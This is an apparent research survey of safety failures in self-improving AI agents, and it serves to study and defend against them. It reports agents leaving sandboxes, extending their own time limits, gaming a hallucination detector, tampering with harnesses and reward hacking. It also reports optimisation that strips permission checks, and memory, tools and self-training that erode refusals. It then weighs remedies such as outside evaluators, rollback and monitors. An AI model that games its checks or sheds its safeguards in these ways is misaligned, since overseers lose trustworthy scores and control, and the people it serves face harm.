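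These rates are low, but a round of STOP can test 25 candidate improvers. At GPT-4's rate of 0.42%, about 10% of such rounds would include at least one candidate without the sandbox. The experiment did not run the revisions through the loop's selection step, so it doesn't show how often the loop would have kept one without the sandbox.

The first version of the AI Scientist, which had very little sandboxing, also tried to extend the time limit its developers had set when some of its experiments ran too long, instead of making them faster. In another run, the number of active processes grew until a person had to intervene. The developers describe these as individual incidents and don't say how often they happened. The same freedom was sometimes useful, as when the system noticed that the developers had forgotten to create a results folder and created it.

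### A perfect score for defeating the detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) gamed its evaluator when Zhang and colleagues ran it for 150 iterations to reduce hallucinated tool use by its agents. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received very long inputs, it sometimes wrote as if it had used a tool and invented the results, including reports that software had passed its tests. The researchers tested each agent on three programming tasks and gave it up to 2 points, based on an automatic hallucination detector and on whether the agent actually used its tools.

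One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the hallucinations. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications, but it had defeated the detector without solving the problem, even though an instruction ruled out the change it made. A loop that returned its highest scorer would have chosen this agent. The team had hidden the detector's code from the agents while they modified themselves. The agents gamed the detector more often when they could see its code, but the team gives no figures for the difference.

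In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for similar problems in published runs of several systems. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check each iteration for edits that undermined the integrity of the process, such as recording a result that did not match what happened. It flagged at least one such edit in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations, 73.6% of those in Hyperagents and 18.3% of those in AFlow, which searches for agent workflows. The final best agents had inherited an average of 3.5 such edits in the DGM and 5.2 in Hyperagents, some of them from the first ten iterations.

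These percentages probably overstate deliberate-looking cheating. They may include ordinary bugs, because an edit could count even if it raised no score. False alarms also accumulate across the edits in an iteration. In a test with edits planted by the researchers, Luna caught 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, Luna would report a problem in 48% of iterations that contain ten harmless edits and no bad ones. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because the researchers put the harmless edits in the same sensitive places as the bad ones.

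### A safeguard lost to an efficiency improvement

A lost safeguard is harder to notice when the new version passes every test. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied small programs that may act only with permission. Each program originally checks its permission before every action. A model asked to make it more efficient might have it reuse the result of an earlier check instead, which is safe only if every later change in permission reaches the program.

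Three models optimized such programs for four generations, and each selected version had to pass the full set of tests. The researchers then added a rule that let someone withdraw permission elsewhere in the system. Under this rule, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimized took unauthorized actions. The programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss work that was still allowed, while those from Qwen3 Coder remained correct. All the original programs also remained correct, so the optimization had created the weakness.

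New tests exposed the problem, but the unsafe program sometimes kept running. In a second experiment, the researchers used the selection functions of the DGM and of OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system. In 22 of 48 runs, scores from before the rule change kept unsafe programs in use through all 100 iterations, although the archive in each of those runs contained a correct alternative. When the researchers updated the scores and continued the search, all 48 runs ended with programs that passed the new tests. Three of those programs still took unauthorized actions on a separate set of tests that combined events in new ways.

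### Why reward hacking fell in AIDE²

AIDE², the system that improved an AI research agent, is evidence that self-modification can also make an agent less prone to gaming. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents speed up kernels, small programs that run on a GPU, and measured each kernel's speed in isolation. They then used the kernels to train three kinds of model. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed or lost over half of that speed-up in training.

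The test covered 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, none of which the improvement loop had used. The starting agent reward-hacked on 21 pairs (55%), the best agent from the first half of the run on 15 (39%), and the final agent on 12 (32%). The agent built by the company's engineers did so on 15 (39%), so the final agent's lead over it could easily be luck. The fall from 21 to 12 is more substantial. However, an agent could also lower its rate by speeding up fewer kernels, since only kernels that got faster in isolation could count as reward hacking.

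Private grading is a plausible explanation. The loop judged each agent on hidden data, so it tended to select against agents that exploited the public score. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had a higher public score than the version they would have replaced. Exploiting the public score is closely related to reward hacking on kernels, which the loop never measured.

The final agent's prompts also remind the model that it will be scored on hidden data and should prefer solutions likely to work on that data. This reminder alone could have changed the agent's behaviour on kernels. Srikanth and colleagues do not know which rewrites caused the fall, and testing the final agent without the reminder would help identify them.

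Both discovered agents come from one run, and the team reports no reward-hacking rates for the other two complete runs. One run can show that self-modification doesn't always increase reward hacking, but not that this kind of loop usually reduces it.

Longer searches can increase reward hacking. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), a study by four of the AIDE² researchers, found that the rate rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of code optimization to 57.8% after 100. This is compatible with the AIDE² comparison, which gave every agent 20 steps. The final agent gamed the test less in a search of that length, but its rate might still rise in a longer one.

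AIDE²'s repair of a private scoring script is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because the fault had been lowering scores. If the fault had raised scores, the same selection rule would have favoured keeping it. The repair also means that the agent's editable code could affect the private evaluation, so the two were not fully separated.

### Evaluators and limits outside the editable code

The simplest remedy is to enforce limits from outside the program being rewritten. Zelikman and colleagues first put STOP's limits in the starting improver's prompt, but later versions of the improver dropped them. The researchers then moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, which the loop did not rewrite. *Hyperagents* describes a stricter arrangement, in which agents run in containers with limits on time, memory and computation, and without general internet access.

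An evaluator can also run outside the editable code, but it still needs information the agent cannot alter. Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic raised its own worth without changing the scoring formula, and the DGM agent defeated a detector whose code it could not see.

The DGM team suggests giving a system an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. This is a more ambitious version of Eurisko's protected layer. But if the rest of the system keeps improving, a fixed evaluator may eventually miss faults it would once have caught.

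*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that an automatic gate cannot be right about every possible program if it always finishes and either accepts or rejects each proposed change. The proof constructs a program that computes whether the gate will accept it, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected, so the gate is wrong either way. The theorem does not show how often a real loop would produce such a program. Hiding the test data would make one harder to build deliberately, because the proposer could not easily predict the gate's decision.

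Hidden data are also hidden from only some parts of a loop. In AIDE², the outer agent that proposed rewrites could see the private grades of earlier versions. When one of the discovered agents became the outer agent in the ignition test, it was trying to raise the same grade that had previously been hidden from it. If a loop keeps using the agents it produces as improvers, it needs further tests that each new improver has never seen.

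A loop that can change its evaluator can raise its scores by lowering the standard. Chen and colleagues found that systems changed their own evaluator, scoring criteria or tests in 14 of the 90 studies that call their system recursively self-improving. In 8 of the 14, the researchers reported no fixed outside reference for checking those changes.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine does have such a reference, the fixed set of judgments on which a new evaluator must beat the old one. Iacob and colleagues intend this to prevent the drift seen in models that train on their own judgments. But an evaluator could do well on the fixed set and still misjudge new kinds of work that the agents learn to produce.

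### Rollback, review and safety in the score

An archive of earlier versions lets a developer undo a harmful change, but only if the loop checks old versions against current tests. In the permission experiments, Zhang, Wang and colleagues varied whether the version being edited and the version in use had to pass the new tests. Checking only the version being edited still left unsafe programs in use in 22 of 72 runs, while checking the version in use left none on the main set of tests.

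Rejecting bad proposals is not enough if the current version is also unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each proposed two repairs for each of 42 programs that had already failed. In 14 of the 84 pairings of model and program, both repairs failed the tests. A rule that kept the current version left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while one that restored the original made the program safe in all 14.

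The original was also a better starting point for repairs. In a related test with three other models, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe after the models had edited the failed version for six generations, compared with one program when they edited the original.

In the main experiment, one rollback rule restored an earlier version only if it passed the current tests, and paused the program if none did. Every run under this rule ended with a fully correct program, and running costs still fell by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. But the researchers never changed the models that proposed edits, and they assumed the tests were correct. Rollback is unreliable if the loop can edit its tests or its archive. Restoring old code also can't undo actions an unsafe version has already taken.

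Human review caught the false perfect score in the DGM experiment, and both the DGM and Hyperagents teams kept detailed records of code changes for such review. Reviewing every change by hand becomes impractical as loops get longer, and a hurried reviewer reading the comments in STOP's programs would have learned only that an edit improved efficiency. Models can help review changes. In the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao, the model that located the most planted bad edits found 86.7% of them but also flagged 9.3% of the harmless ones. If the loop can also edit the reviewing model, that model's standards can drift like those of any other evaluator.

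Including safety in the score favors changes that preserve it, but in a weighted average, a gain in task performance can outweigh a loss of safety. Suppose task performance counts for 80% of the score and safety for 20%. A change that raises performance from 50 to 60 and lowers safety from 100 to 70 raises the total from 60 to 62, so the loop accepts it. Requiring every version to pass a minimum safety test would prevent this if the test covered the behavior that became less safe. The test also has to check that the agent completes permitted work, since an agent that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

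A system can still game a minimum standard, as the hallucination experiment suggests, and the standard covers only the conditions its designers thought to test. A Gödel machine would need a proof that each rewrite served its existing goal, but a loop that relies on tests has no such guarantee. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* warns that a change could look harmless throughout the search and cause harm only under conditions that first arise when people use the system.

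## What happens to trained-in safety when agents update memory, tools and weights

An agent that refuses to write malware usually does so because of its base model's training, not a rule in its scaffold. A loop that edits only the scaffold leaves the weights, and therefore that training, unchanged. But the loop can change what the model reads before it answers, how many answers it writes and which one the agent uses. A model that refuses a request sent alone may comply when the request follows several pages of notes on how to finish tasks.

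*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results, even without an attacker. It studies four ways this can happen: further training of the model, growth of the agent's memory, new tools, and changes to the workflow (the sequence of model calls that produces an answer).

### Four routes to misevolution

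The table gives some of their results for three of the routes:

| Route | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Absolute Zero, with a 7-billion-weight coding model | Refused requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Model | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Completed unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a separate system that repairs software | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
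| Workflow | AFlow, searching for a better way to write code | Refused requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The memory result is the most striking, because the model initially refused almost every malicious request and its weights never changed. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on the ordinary bug reports in SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies that had worked. It then refused only about half of the malicious requests when those strategies were in its prompt. It fulfilled 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. Harm grew less than refusals fell because the agent neither refused nor fulfilled the remaining quarter.

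Agents can also learn bad shortcuts from memory. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of past actions and customer feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave seven models a new request in each setting. The models chose a harmful action in an average of about 72% of cases, but never did so without the histories. In one case, a medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. This is reward hacking, since the agent repeats whatever earned good ratings. The experiment shows that memory can have this effect, but because the researchers wrote the histories by hand, the 72% figure doesn't measure how often an agent's own memory would cause it.

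AFlow's harmless-looking new workflow wrote three answers instead of one and had the model choose the best, which tended to be the most detailed. If each answer had an independent 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the 5.6% the researchers measured. One model's answers to the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, but the calculation shows how a selection step can remove most refusals without making the model more willing to comply.

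The study reports no rates for tools from before self-evolution. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered. In one pair, the tool unpacked archive files, and the second task supplied an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. The agents also rarely noticed malicious code hidden in popular software projects that they were turning into tools. The best model refused 7.3% of the 371 altered projects. This is mainly a failure to detect danger, so training a model to refuse harmful requests would not necessarily prevent it.

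### Comparing agents that evolve with agents that don't

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memories of harmless tasks alone can weaken safety. All seven models tested carried out a larger share of harmful instructions on all three safety benchmarks after building up memories from ordinary web or household tasks. GPT-4o completed 50% of the harmful browser tasks, up from 37%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 23%, up from 17%.

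Longer prompts alone can make models less reliable, so the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then completed 38% of the harmful browser tasks, compared with 51% when it used memories it had collected during the run. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agent less safe, although each memory was harmless. The researchers attribute this to the memories describing how to carry out tasks and almost never when to stop.

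Some of the measured decline in safety reflects a gain in ability. Zhao and colleagues examined cases where memory turned a safe outcome unsafe. In the household tests, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the memory had corrected the format of the agent's output. Before the correction, the agent had failed to complete the harmful task rather than refusing it.

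In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) tried to trace individual failures to earlier updates. Their agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user and could change their own instructions, memory procedures or tools during a series of tasks. The researchers then switched off updates and gave each agent and an unevolved copy the same safety tests. The evolved agents failed 43.9% of 720 tests, and the unevolved copies failed none.

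That contrast comes largely from how the researchers chose the tests. They began with tests the unevolved agent had passed, then revised the wording to find versions that only the evolved agent failed. Across all the versions they tried, the evolved agents failed 32.2% and the unevolved agents 24.3%. This smaller gap of 7.9 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, though it may still be too large because the researchers were looking for failures of this kind. In 514 cases only the evolved agent failed, and in 242 only the unevolved one did, so self-evolution sometimes prevented a failure.

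On the selected tests, the evolved agents also completed more tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Agents that could change their tools failed most often. One had written a tool that left private details visible unless the caller asked it to hide them. Because the comparison covers the whole series of updates, it can't show which tool or memory caused a failure. That would require comparing the agent with a copy that differed only in that item.

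*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills. Performance on ordinary tasks rose in 15 of them and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17, so usefulness and safety don't always move in opposite directions. A saved skill can cause harm later only if the agent uses it again. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session, and 15 caused harm there.

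### Training a model on its own data

Changes to a model's weights are harder to undo than changes to its memory, and their danger was known before self-training agents became common. A 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, cited by Das and colleagues, found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In self-training, the developer also has less control over the training examples because the model writes them.

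Absolute Zero is a self-play system that trains a model on coding problems the model writes itself, and checks its answers by running the code. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training. All four became less safe on three general benchmarks, by about 3 to 12 percentage points, and the two coding models stopped refusing nearly all requests for malicious code. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. One plausible reason is that the training rewards solved problems but never refusals.

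Two of the four were "base" models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, so they had relatively little trained-in safety to lose. AgentGen, which trains on tasks it generates in simulated environments, started from an assistant version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and also became less safe.

SEAgent trained on tasks that became harder as it improved. Before training, it refused a request to insert a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers, but afterwards it complied. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs (tests meant to block automated users).

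*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compared groups of agents that updated their weights with groups that relied on memory, all without outside correction. The weight-updating system followed Dr. Zero, the self-play method for learning to search for documents. Both kinds of group became less truthful and more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. The memory groups' resistance to jailbreaks declined more slowly, but their truthfulness declined more sharply.

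### If every update keeps 99% of a safeguard

If each accepted update keeps 99% of a safeguard's effectiveness, the fraction remaining after *n* updates is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% after 10 updates, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100.

Each step would be hard to notice. If the original model refused every harmful request, the first update would cause one or two failures on average in a test of 160 requests, the size of the malicious-code benchmark, and none in a fifth of such tests. A loop that compared each version only with the previous one might accept every update. After 20 updates, the same test would show about 29 failures, so a comparison with the original model would reveal the decline.

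The calculation assumes that every update does the same proportional damage and none restores what earlier ones removed. Self-training comes closest to this pattern. When Shao and colleagues tested Absolute Zero models every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. But one training run can affect different safeguards at very different rates. The 7-billion-weight coding model's share of safe answers to general harmful requests fell from 70.5% to 63.5%. If that loss had been spread evenly over the 200 steps, each step would have kept 99.95% of the previous step's share. The model's refusals of malicious coding requests fell much further, and by the same calculation each step would have kept 98%.

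Safety declines in different patterns when agents update their memory. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, harmful behaviour rose quickly and then levelled off above its starting rate, though safety declined somewhat further in runs of more than 800 steps. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved safely for 50 rounds but had suddenly got worse by round 60. Between those rounds, it received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

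A safeguard can also seem intact until it fails completely. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested an agent whose notes sometimes contained another person's login details and whose prompt had four overlapping rules against using them. In each round, the loop tried deleting one rule and kept the deletion if the agent scored higher on a batch of 40 tasks. Deleting a rule caused almost no visible harm as long as another effective rule remained, yet five of six loops run this way eventually lost their protection.

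In the experiment, the effect of these written rules depended heavily on the base model's behaviour. Under one final set of rules, the model used in the loop misused the login details in 2.5% of runs, while a weaker model did so in 57.5%. Two stronger models did so in at most 5% of runs. An operator who reuses an evolved scaffold with a cheaper model may therefore not discover that it is unsafe until after the switch.

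In So and colleagues' second environment, the rules took up so many of the agent's permitted steps that deleting them improved its score. The researchers tried accepting only statistically significant improvements, but 7 of 12 loops still lost their protection. In one comparison, all six loops stayed protected with batches of 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection with batches of 40, because the larger batches made the smaller gain from deleting a rule detectable. The same pressure would act on trained-in refusals wherever refusing lowers an agent's score.

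### Repairs and what they cost

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each route. For the model, they added a short round of safety training after self-training had finished. For memory, they told the agent to treat past experience as reference and decide for itself, and for the workflow they told the step that chooses an answer to consider safety. The last column gives the share of the lost safety that each repair restored:

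| Repair | Original agent | After self-evolution | After repair | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training (safe answers, 7-billion-weight base model) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Instruction about memory (refusals) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Instruction in the workflow (refusals) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

Safety training reversed most of a small loss in safety but required extra computation. The researchers ran it only once, so the result doesn't show whether including safety examples in every round of self-training would prevent the decline. The two instructions required almost no extra computation but left most of a much larger loss. Emptying the memory would remove its effect entirely, since the weights are unchanged, but the agent would also lose anything useful it had learned.

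When one model was importing tools, an instruction to check whether a project was safe raised its refusal rate for malicious projects from 7.3% to 69.0%. These rates cover only malicious projects, so they don't show whether the model would still accept safe ones.

Zhao and colleagues gave self-evolving agents 50 harmful tasks among the ordinary ones. Saving the agents' refusals to memory largely stopped the rise in harmful behaviour, but the agents then completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. Saving examples in which they had carried out the harmful tasks made them steadily less safe.

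Checking updates before they take effect can work without lowering task success, but not in every setting. One method that So and colleagues tested removes each safety rule in turn and accepts an update only if the remaining rules still prevent harm. In the login experiment, it kept all six loops protected. With a weaker model, the final agents misused login details in 4% of runs, compared with 48% after ordinary selection, and completed about as many harmless tasks (37% versus 36%). In the environment where the rules used up the agent's steps, the method kept every loop protected but lowered task success by 35 percentage points. A similar check for trained-in safety would test whether the model in each new version still refuses without the scaffold's safety rules.

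A developer can also allow the updates and watch for their effects. Das and colleagues trained a monitor to read the reasoning that Kimi K2.5, one of the models they studied, wrote before acting. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, almost a tenth. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory but only 55% of the harm from changed tools. When the fault is in a tool's code, the agent's reasoning about calling the tool can show no sign of it.
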